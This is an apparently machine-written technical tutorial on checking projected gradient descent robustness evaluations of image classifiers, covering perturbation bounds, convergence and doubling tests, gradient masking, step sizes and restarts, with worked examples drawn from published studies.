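# Checking a projected gradient descent attack: convergence, perturbation bounds and when a defence is broken

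## What a PGD robustness score measures

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for finding small changes to an input that make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers mostly use it to measure how well image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, withstand such changes. The resulting score, called robust accuracy, is the percentage of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. A high robust accuracy can mean either that the classifier is robust or that PGD missed changes that would have caused errors.

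An adversarial example is an image altered within some allowed limit so that the model misclassifies it. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Shifting the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record made GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, label it a gibbon with high confidence. The paper's explanation is largely that many small changes add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. Changing every value by ε, in whichever direction raises the total, raises it by ε × m × n. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so on a scale from 0 to 1, changing each by 0.031 can move the total by about 95 times as much as changing a single value of average weight from 0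 to 1.

### The bound and the threat model

A "small" perturbation is usually defined by the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. The perturbation bound, ε, caps that norm. With ε = 8/255, about 0.031, each colour value may move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and all of them may change at once. This is the standard bound on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that researchers use to test most defences.

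The bound is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on a threat model because a robustness claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Here the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model and its defence, including the weights (a white-box attack), and can change pixels within ε. An adversarial example outside the bound does not refute a claim about inputs inside it. Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is a poor match for real attackers, who have no reason to keep their changes within a norm bound. They defend it because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

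### From one step to many

The simplest attack under this bound is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) )

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The gradient ∇ₓL holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each number, and FGSM then moves every pixel value the full distance ε in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, no perturbation inside the bound could raise it more, since the l-infinity norm limits each pixel value separately. For logistic regression, a linear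 classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Neural networks are only roughly linear, and only nearby. The gradient at the original image can be a bad guide to the loss 8/255 away. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM's designers built it for speed, and that an iterated version with smaller steps does better. PGD is that iterated version, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

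xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

The differences from FGSM are these.

- **The gradient is fresh at every step.** PGD computes it at the current image xₜ, so the direction can change as the image moves.
- **The step size α is smaller than ε.** Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 inside a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.
- **The projection Π pulls the result back inside the bound.** Under the l-infinity norm this is simple: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the nearest allowed value. A second operation, clipping, returns any value below 0 or above 1 to the valid range, because no image file can hold it.
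- **The search starts at a random point inside the bound.** Florian Tramèr and colleagues give a reason for this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training a network on one-step adversarial examples can degrade the information in its gradient, and adding a random step before FGSM made a stronger attack on every model they tried.
- **The attack can restart.** A restart is another complete run on the same image from a new random point, and the image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for instance, used 20 steps and three restarts, and kept the worst result for each image.

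(The name says "descent" although the attack climbs. Raising the loss is the same thing as descending on its negative.)

This example works through one step by hand to show the order of operations. It uses three pixel values on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8, α = 2 and invented gradients. Dividing the pixel values, ε and α by 255 gives the scale used elsewhere.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
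| Original value | 120 | 200 | 3 |
| Range within ε | 112 to 128 | 192 to 208 | −5 to 11 |
| Random start | 127 | 197 | 1 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.9 | −0.002 | −0.4 |
| After a step of 2 | 129 | 195 | −1 |
| After projection | 128 | 195 | −1 |
| After clipping | 128 | 195 | 0 |

Pixel A overshoots the bound, and projection brings it back by one. Pixel C is within the bound at −1, but pixel values can't be negative, so clipping sets it to 0. Pixel B moves as far as the others despite a gradient hundreds of times smaller. That can be a mistake, but PGD can undo it. If the gradient for B turns positive at the new image, the next step moves B back up. FGSM, starting from the original values with the same signs, would have moved the pixels to 128, 192 and 0 in its only step.

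The extra steps can lower the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples generated by PGD, a method known as adversarial training, and then attacked it at the standard bound. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

### Why the score is an upper bound

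All three attacks ran against the same network at the same bound, and only the search improved. So 56.1% overstated the network's robustness, and 45.8% may overstate it too.

The quantity that everyone would like to know has a clean definition. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, define it as the fraction of test inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification. The important word is "no". An image counts as robust only if the classifier is right on every valid image within ε of it. PGD tries a few dozen or a few thousand of these images. If it finds one that the classifier gets wrong, the matter is settled for that test image, since the perturbed image is there for anyone to check. If it finds none, the test image may be robust, or the adversarial example may lie somewhere PGD did not go. Errors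 therefore run in one direction only:

true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy measured with PGD

This makes the score unlike an ordinary test accuracy. A classifier's accuracy on a random sample of unaltered images is as likely to be too high as too low, and a bigger sample brings it closer to the true value. But a bigger sample doesn't reduce the gap between PGD and the worst case. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same point about loss. Any attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and they call the gap the model's *obscurity* to the attack. This gap can be large. PixelDefend, which cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, had an accuracy of 75% under attack on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation. Uesato and colleagues reduced this to below 10% with an attack that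 didn't use the defence's gradients, so its obscurity to the earlier attack was more than 65 percentage points.

True robust accuracy can sometimes be computed exactly, without relying on an attack. Tjeng and colleagues translated whole networks into systems of linear constraints with some whole-number variables, then used a solver to either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. For one classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the rest, so its true robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. Across the networks they tested, the solver also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack, so the gap between measured and true robust accuracy is not confined to peculiar defences. But exact verification takes a lot of computation, and Carlini and colleagues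 wrote in 2019 that it was often intractable even for networks of modest size.

A proof that covers only some of the images still gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, to go with the upper bound from the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports an MNIST classifier that kept 93.96% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed combination of four attacks, two of which are self-tuning versions of PGD. The classifier's designers had already proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so the true value lies in an interval of less than one percentage point. Most defences have no proven lower bound, and then only evidence about the quality of the attack can show that the upper bound is close to the true value.

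### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is normally calculated over the whole test set, including images that the model misclassified before any attack. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) follows current usage in defining robust accuracy as the percentage of test samples classified correctly under attack, and it reports results for PGD and AutoAttack side by side.

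Attack success rate, the share of inputs misclassified under attack, has a less settled definition. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers count an adversarial example only if the model classified the original image correctly, while others do not. This choice changes the success rate a good deal. Croce and Hein report that the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Out of 10,000 test images, the model classified 8,714 correctly before the attack and 4,404 after it, so the attack turned 4,310 right answers into wrong ones.

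- Counting every image that ends up misclassified, the success rate is 5,596 out of 10,000, or 56.0%.
- Counting only images that were right to begin with, it is 4,310 out of 8,714, or 49.5%.
- Dividing the newly misclassified images by the whole test set gives 43.1%.

The last of these can mislead anyone checking an attack at very large bounds. It can never exceed the model's clean accuracy, here 87.14%, so even a perfect attack would score below 100%. The middle version can reverse a ranking. Another model in Croce and Hein's comparison has a clean accuracy of 80.89% and a robust accuracy of 43.48%. It gets fewer images right under attack than the model of Mądry and colleagues, yet the success rate against it, among images it had classified correctly before the attack, is lower (46.2% against 49.5%) because it had fewer right answers to lose.

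Durgule also analyses attack paths only for images that the model initially classifies correctly. This is sensible for studying when an attack succeeds, since images misclassified from the start provide no evidence about that. For comparing defences, robust accuracy over all test images is safer, and any success rate should be reported with its denominator.

### When the gradient is no help

PGD depends on the gradient at every step, but a model can have adversarial examples everywhere and still have no usable gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for this problem. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by comparing it with stored ones.

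OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives an even simpler example. If a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", a tiny change to the picture slightly changes these probabilities, and the gradient shows which changes favour "cat". If the same classifier reports only its top answer, "airplane", a tiny change almost always leaves that answer the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves the image from its starting point. Robust accuracy then comes out close to clean accuracy, and the defence looks nearly perfect even though the classifier labels every picture as it did before. An attacker can still train a second, smooth model to imitate the first and find adversarial examples for the copy, which often work on the original too.

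Few people would propose this as a defence, but the same thing happens by accident. Croce and Hein point out that if a network is so confident that the computer rounds the correct class's probability to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero.

Two repairs are common. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is for defences that use randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws and steps in the average direction. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is for defences with a component that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real component when computing the model's output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a denoiser, whose output is nearly the same as its input, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the denoiser returned its input unchanged.

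### Where the checks come from

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed BPDA and applied both techniques to nine defences that a leading machine learning conference, ICLR, had accepted that year. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defences' own designers had chosen. Out of this work came five warning signs:

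- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, made without access to the model's internals, does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no bound on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger bound does not bring a higher success rate.

Each sign describes an attack that succeeds less often than it should. An attacker with the model's weights can do anything an attacker without them can, and a bound of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 4/255 allows. With no bound, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so the attack should always succeed. Any of these signs therefore shows that the attack is weak, whether or not the defence is robust. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the attack is sound, and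 Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the signs might not cover every case of masking.

Carlini (2018) turned the experience into practical advice in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a web page he has since marked as out of date. Its replacement is a 2019 paper by Carlini and eight co-authors, including Athalye, Goodfellow, Papernot and Mądry. Their checklist includes the five signs and many other items, such as doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack gets stronger. They included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed.

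They also ask readers not to follow the list mechanically, because the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of them, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, then among the strongest defences known, does not. This caution proved justified a year later, when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop was more than ten percentage points. They found that even researchers who had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could produce a faulty evaluation, and attributed this to the need to retune attacks for every new defence.

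## Testing whether enough iterations were run

Stopping PGD too early is the easiest way to get an inflated robust accuracy. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) points to two flawed evaluations of published defences, one using only 7 steps of PGD and the other only 10. An attack has converged when more iterations no longer change the measured robust accuracy beyond noise. Checking this takes computing time but is simple, so it makes sense to do it before any subtler checks.

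No fixed number of iterations is always enough. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks with a perturbation bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) generally converge in under 1,000 steps of 1/255, and sometimes in under 100. But they cite work in which a million iterations were needed. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so surviving only the shorter attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

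### How far the attack can travel

Multiplying the number of steps by the step size can show that an attack is too short. In N steps of size α, PGD can move a pixel value by at most N × α. Starting from the clean image, it needs at least ε/α steps to reach the edge of the bound. A random start can put a pixel at one edge when the damaging value lies at the other, so PGD may need 2ε/α steps to cross the whole range. The table applies this to steps of 2/255, where 20 steps can move a pixel value by at most 40/255.

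| Bound ε | Steps from clean value to edge | Steps from edge to edge | Are 20 steps enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 16/255 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 32/255 | 16 | 32 | Only from the clean image |
| 64/255 | 32 | 64 | No |

At 8/255 the attack has at least 12 more steps than it needs. At 64/255, an attack that starts from the clean image can change each pixel value by at most 40/255, so a score labelled "64/255" would describe an attack at 40/255. A random start helps some pixels. If the start is uniform between −64/255 and +64/255, a pixel value can reach the edge that the gradient points to only if it begins within 40/255 of that edge, which happens with probability 40/128, or 31%. (Clipping shortens the distance for very dark and very bright pixels.) A larger bound therefore needs more steps or larger steps.

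Taking enough steps to cover the distance is only a minimum requirement, because the gradient can change sign on the way and each step in the wrong direction takes another to undo. The 7-step attack of Mądry and colleagues could move a pixel by up to 14/255. That is more than enough to get from the clean value to the edge of an 8/255 bound, but slightly less than the 16/255 needed to cross from one edge to the other. Their 20-step attack still lowered the accuracy further.

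Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into the travel limit with data that aren't images. They attacked a small neural network that sorts records of network traffic into benign and malicious, after rescaling every feature to have a standard deviation of 1. The bounds ran up to 0.30, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01. To their surprise it did less damage than FGSM, which takes a single step. They then varied the step size and averaged the network's accuracy over all bounds from 0 to 0.30:

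| Attack | Farthest travel | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full bound | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beats FGSM only when its steps are large enough to add up to the largest perturbation bound. The paper attributes this to a peculiarity of rescaled tabular data, but its explanation miscounts ten steps of 0.01 as 0.30. They total 0.10, a third of the largest bound, and the same shortfall would weaken an attack on images. The paper recommends a step size of ε/N, the bound divided by the number of steps. A pixel can then move from its clean value to the edge of the allowed range only if its gradient never changes sign, so a larger step or more steps of the same size would be safer.

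### The doubling test

Once the travel is ample, the test itself is simple.

1. Choose a fixed set of test images, preferably the whole test set and otherwise at least 1,000, and use the same images throughout.
2. Run PGD and record the loss and the predicted label for every image at every step.
3. Plot robust accuracy against the number of iterations and find where the curve goes flat.
4. Double the number of iterations. If robust accuracy falls by more than noise, the attack had not converged, and the number needs doubling again.

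With a fixed step size and the same starting point, the first 100 steps of a 200-step run are identical to a 100-step run, so one long run gives every point on the plot. An attack whose step sizes depend on the total number of iterations, such as the self-tuning versions of PGD in AutoAttack, must be rerun from the start for each length.

Doubling the number of steps is a better test than adding ten more, because late progress is slow. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier at a bound of 4/255 with steps of 1/255. Its accuracy was 48.7% after 5 steps, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. The drop of five percentage points between 5 and 10 steps shows that 5 were clearly too few. Between 50 and 200 steps, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so adding ten steps to the 50 would have changed almost nothing,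 and a hasty evaluator could have taken this for convergence. Xie and colleagues consider the attack converged at 200 steps. The flattening makes this plausible, but they don't report the 400-step run needed to check it.

Robust accuracy is a coarse measure of progress, since it changes only when an image tips over into a wrong class. The loss shows progress earlier. If an image's loss is still climbing at the last step, a longer attack might break it. Pintor and colleagues turn this into an automatic check. For each image, let L̂ₜ be the highest loss that the attack has reached by step t. After n steps, compute

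D = (L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋₁₀) / (L̂ₙ − L̂₀)

D is the share of the total rise in loss that came in the last ten steps. The published test is for an attack that minimises a loss, so its signs are reversed. It flags an image if D is 1% or more. Suppose the loss starts at 0.20, reaches 1.67 by step 90 and 1.70 by step 100. Then D is 0.03/1.50, or 2%, and the image needs a longer run. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole attack, so D is 100% for every image whose loss rose.

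If the loss is still climbing steadily at the last iteration, the attack needs more iterations. If it jumps up and down instead, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a smaller step size.

Loss curves of this kind helped to explain the failure of adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a 2018 defence that trains a classifier to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarial version. Its designers claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a bound of 16/255, against an attacker who aims for a randomly chosen wrong label. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) started with the designers' own evaluation code, which ran 20 steps of PGD by default. Raising this to 100 cut the accuracy significantly, and their own version of PGD, with up to 1,000 steps, reduced it to 0.6%. The comparison with the claimed 27.9% is flawed because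 they attacked the models that the designers had released, and the designers said that the figure came from other models. The loss curves for single images are still informative, whichever models the claim rested on. PGD needed more steps against the ALP network than against an undefended one, but at 16/255 both networks had roughly 0% accuracy, so stopping at 20 steps made ALP look more robust than it was.

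### Keeping the best image

The PGD update has no rule for stopping at an adversarial example. With a constant step size the image keeps moving, and it may be misclassified at step 31 but classified correctly again at step 40. A program that checks only step 40 will count the image as robust. Pintor and colleagues call this a silent success. They found that PGD in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image, whether or not it was adversarial.

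This error also makes the doubling test unreliable. If robust accuracy is measured only on the images from the last iteration, it can rise when the attack gets longer. It can also stay flat while some images become adversarial and others stop being adversarial.

The fix is to keep the best image from the whole run. This adds little computation, because PGD already runs the classifier at each step to get the gradient, and only the final image needs an extra pass. Any misclassified image should rank above any correctly classified one, with the loss deciding only between images of the same kind. Suppose that at one step the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and a wrong class 0.45. The image is misclassified, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. At a later step the correct class has 0.35 and no other class has more than 0.30, so the image is classified correctly even though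 the loss has risen to 1.05. Ranking by loss alone would keep the later image and discard the misclassified one.

If the program does this, robust accuracy can never rise as a run continues, at least for a deterministic model, so a rising curve points to a bug.

### Many steps against one

A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is among the five warning signs, but Rajhans and Khawarev's result shows that it can have an ordinary cause. Before suspecting gradient masking, an evaluator should multiply the step size by the number of steps to check whether the iterative attack can reach the perturbation bound.

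The comparison between PGD and FGSM works best image by image. Suppose PGD breaks 600 of 1,000 images and FGSM breaks 450, including 15 on which PGD failed. Those 15 images have adversarial examples, so they should count as broken in the final score. They are also the obvious place to look for a weakness in the PGD run. If there are many such images, the PGD attack needs repair even though it breaks more images overall.

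### When a small drop is noise

Suppose that a model correctly classifies 520 of 1,000 images after a 100-step attack and 510 after a 200-step attack. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points for each score here. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be 2.2 points, and a one-point drop could easily be due to chance.

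But the scores come from the same images. Most of the 1.6 points reflects luck in which images were in the sample, and that luck is the same for both runs. The comparison should rest on the images whose outcome changed. Let b be the number that survived the short run but not the long one, and c the number that survived the long run but not the short one. The drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

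√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

| Lost in the longer run (b) | Regained (c) | Drop | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.0 points | 0.37 points |
| 60 | 50 | 1.0 points | 1.05 points |

With 12 images lost and 2 regained, the net drop of 10 images is 2.7 standard errors. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time, so the attack had probably not converged. With 60 lost and 50 regained, the same net drop is within noise, though so many reversals suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the random start.

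Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the same uncertainty with a paired bootstrap in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. The bootstrap repeatedly draws images from the sample at random, with replacement, keeps both results for each image together, and recalculates the difference. In one comparison of two ways to retrain the same model, the accuracy lost between 10 and 200 steps was 3.7 points smaller with one method than with the other, with an interval from 1.6 to 5.9 points.

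If the long run continues the short one and the program keeps the best image found so far, c is zero. Each lost image then has an adversarial example that the shorter run missed, so the losses among these 1,000 images are not noise. The loss rate for other images is still uncertain, since even zero losses among 1,000 images are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a general rate of up to about 0.3%. But a defence that uses randomness can give the same image different labels each time, so it helps to repeat the shorter attack with several random seeds and measure how much the score varies without extra iterations.

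A real drop in accuracy can still be too small to affect the claim being tested. Losing 0.3 points makes no difference to a claim that a defence raises robust accuracy from 10% to 50%, but it matters a lot if the claim is a half-point improvement over a rival.

### A plateau and a collapse

Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, give an example of a curve that has gone flat. MemLoss is a form of adversarial training that reuses adversarial examples from earlier passes through the training data. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained in this way at the standard bound of 8/255:

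| PGD steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23% |
| 200 | 52.13% |
| 500 | 52.10% |
| 1,000 | 52.10% |

Increasing the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 improved the attack by at most 0.13 percentage points, or 13 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Doubling the steps from 500 to 1,000 didn't improve it at all. By the test above, 40 steps were nearly enough and 500 certainly were. Mahdi and colleagues also take the flat curve as a sign that the model does not mask its gradients. This goes too far, because a classifier that reports only its top label would also produce a perfectly flat curve.

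Some of the models that Huang and colleagues tested are at the other extreme. They collected 42 pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They froze each encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top of it to recognise 100 of the ImageNet classes. They tested every encoder on the same 994 images, and the score counts only the images its classifier got right before the attack.

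The main experiment limited the l2 norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.25. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 0.16/255 per colour value, far less than the standard bound allows. The short attack had 10 steps and the long one 200. Each consisted of five runs with a step size of ε/4 and five with a step size of ε/10. For each image, Huang and colleagues compared the final results of these ten runs and a one-step attack, and kept the most damaging.

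The encoder ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 attack steps and 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16, also a vision transformer, lost only 2.0 points from the same increase in steps. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points.

The short attack's ten steps of ε/4 can cover 2.5ε, more than the full width of the allowed region, so it could have reached the adversarial examples but had too few steps to find them. Even 200 steps weren't enough for the score to converge. In a further test of ViT-B/16, the score fell from 8.2% at 200 steps to 5.9% at 500, a loss of more than a quarter of the remaining correct answers. Huang and colleagues settled on 200 because the ranking of encoders by points lost was almost the same at 500, which is a good reason when the aim is to rank encoders.

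Running too few steps can also reverse the ranking of two models. Under a self-tuning version of PGD, a ConvNeXt-Small encoder scored 55.5% at 10 steps, compared with 39.8% for ResNet-18. At 100 steps, ConvNeXt-Small scored 28.0% and ResNet-18 scored 38.1%.

### Signs of collapse in a short attack

The long attack on these encoders took 41 GPU-hours and the short one 2.15, so it would be useful to know in advance which scores will collapse. The score from the short attack does not help predict this. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.006 between the score at 10 steps and the number of points lost by 200. A rank correlation is +1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

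They got a better prediction from four numbers that the short attack produces anyway. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The margin M is the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival on the clean image, and the attack tries to push this difference below zero. L is the largest drop in margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the bound, on the assumption that the network is linear. F is the drop that a one-step attack really achieves, and P is the drop that PGD achieves. Dividing by L gives three "margin-drop coordinates":

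- slack, λ = M/L
- shortfall, κ = (L − F)/L
- drift, ρ = (P − F)/L

The margin left after the attack, in units of L, is λ + κ − 1 − ρ. The attack fails if this margin is positive. Two example images with invented values show what information the coordinates add.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin, M | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Predicted drop, L | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Drop after one step, F | 2.0 | 0.4 |
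| Drop after 10 steps of PGD, P | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Slack, λ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shortfall, κ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Drift, ρ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Margin left, in units of L | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both images survive 10 steps by the same margin. The network behaves as if it were linear around image A. One step did all the damage that the gradient predicted, and the next nine added none. Around image B, the single step did little of the predicted damage, and PGD made up the difference by changing direction. It was still finding more damaging directions at the end of the run, so a longer run may well do more damage. Huang and colleagues compared real images of these two kinds from one encoder, with similar slack and a similar balance of shortfall and drift. They found that 11 of the 12 images like A survived 200 steps, compared with 6 of the 18 like B.

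The median drift of an encoder's images in the short attack had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the points the encoder went on to lose in the long attack. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 of the 42 encoders, the 11 with the highest drift would all be among the 17 that lost 20 points or more. The 11 with the highest scores in the short attack would include 5 of those 17, and 11 chosen at random would include between 4 and 5 on average. The correlation was +0.882 in a separate set of 11 encoders. It was +0.819 under an l-infinity bound of 0.375/255, where ViT-B/16 lost 27.7 points between 10 and 100 steps.

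The correlation is less precise than three decimal places imply, because encoders from the same family resemble each other. Allowing for this widens the interval to between 0.42 and 0.95. A bigger limitation for testing defences is that the 42 encoders are undefended and were attacked with very small perturbations. Huang and colleagues also tried four robust encoders, and none lost anything between 10 and 200 steps. But their slack was so large that the bound of 0.25 hardly threatened them, so the result is little evidence of how robust models behave at bounds that do. Drift is best suited to deciding which of many models most need a long attack, but when there is only one defence to evaluate, it is simpler to run the long attack.

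### What loss curves cannot compare

Loss curves show whether an attack on a given model is still making progress. They are less useful for judging which of two models is more robust, as a trajectory study by Durgule illustrates. Durgule trained three copies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Durgule then ran PGD from a single random start on 3,000 correctly classified images per network, recording the loss at each of 20 steps. Each step was ε/4, so the attack could travel up to 5ε in total, and the average loss levelled off before the last step.

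The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, which ended at averages of 0.388 and 0.440. But at ε = 0.2, one had a robust accuracy of 8.35% and the other 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the average loss does not reliably separate strong models from weak ones.

That conclusion needs narrowing, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1. At that bound the networks were almost equally robust:

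| Network | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The similar loss curves were consistent with the networks' similar accuracies at the bound where the curves were plotted, but they did not show how differently the networks would behave when the bound doubled. Durgule found a clearer difference in the step at which each image was first misclassified. The network trained at ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps, while the other network's failures were more scattered. These results come from one small architecture on one simple dataset and may not carry over to larger models. Even so, an evaluator who claims robustness at several bounds should plot the loss and repeat the doubling test at each of them.

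## Step size, restarts and loss: why a plateau can mislead

A flat curve shows that an attack has stopped improving, but not that it has found the worst perturbation inside the bound. With another step size, starting point or loss, PGD may level off at a lower robust accuracy. The doubling test can't reveal this, because it changes only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss went flat after a few iterations at every step size except the smallest. No step size reached as high a loss as a self-adjusting version of PGD did on the same images.

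### Steps that are too large or too small

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the full step α, even if it is already close to its most damaging value. Suppose the loss is highest when one pixel value changes by +3/255, and α is 2/255. Starting from the clean image, its change goes to +2/255, then +4/255, then back to +2/255. It never reaches +3/255, although steps of 1/255 would get it there. When thousands of pixel values overshoot like this, the loss fluctuates below its maximum, and a plot of the best loss so far looks flat.

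Very small steps, by contrast, leave the image stuck at the nearest local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than anywhere close by, even if the loss is much higher elsewhere within the bound.

A step of 2ε is as wide as the whole allowed range, so projection puts every pixel value that moves at one edge of its range or the other. Croce and Hein liken PGD with this step to an informed random search. They compared it with steps of ε/10 and ε/4, using 100 iterations, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss:

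| CIFAR-10 model | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 36.45% |

On the first model, the moderate steps work best and come within a point of AutoAttack. On the second, steps of ε/10 and ε/4 give accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but both are nearly twice the accuracy under AutoAttack, so similar results across step sizes don't show that the attack is strong. The huge step works better on this model, probably because it jumps between local maxima that trap smaller steps.

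### One unlucky start

Even with a well-chosen step size, PGD can find only a maximum that it can reach from its starting point. If a fraction q of random starts leads to an adversarial example, then r independent starts find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ʳ. With q = 30%, at least one of ten starts succeeds 97% of the time. With q = 1%, that falls to 10%, and reaching 99% takes about 460 starts. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier work found at least ten random starts effective, but ten is too few for a model with many images for which q is about 1%.

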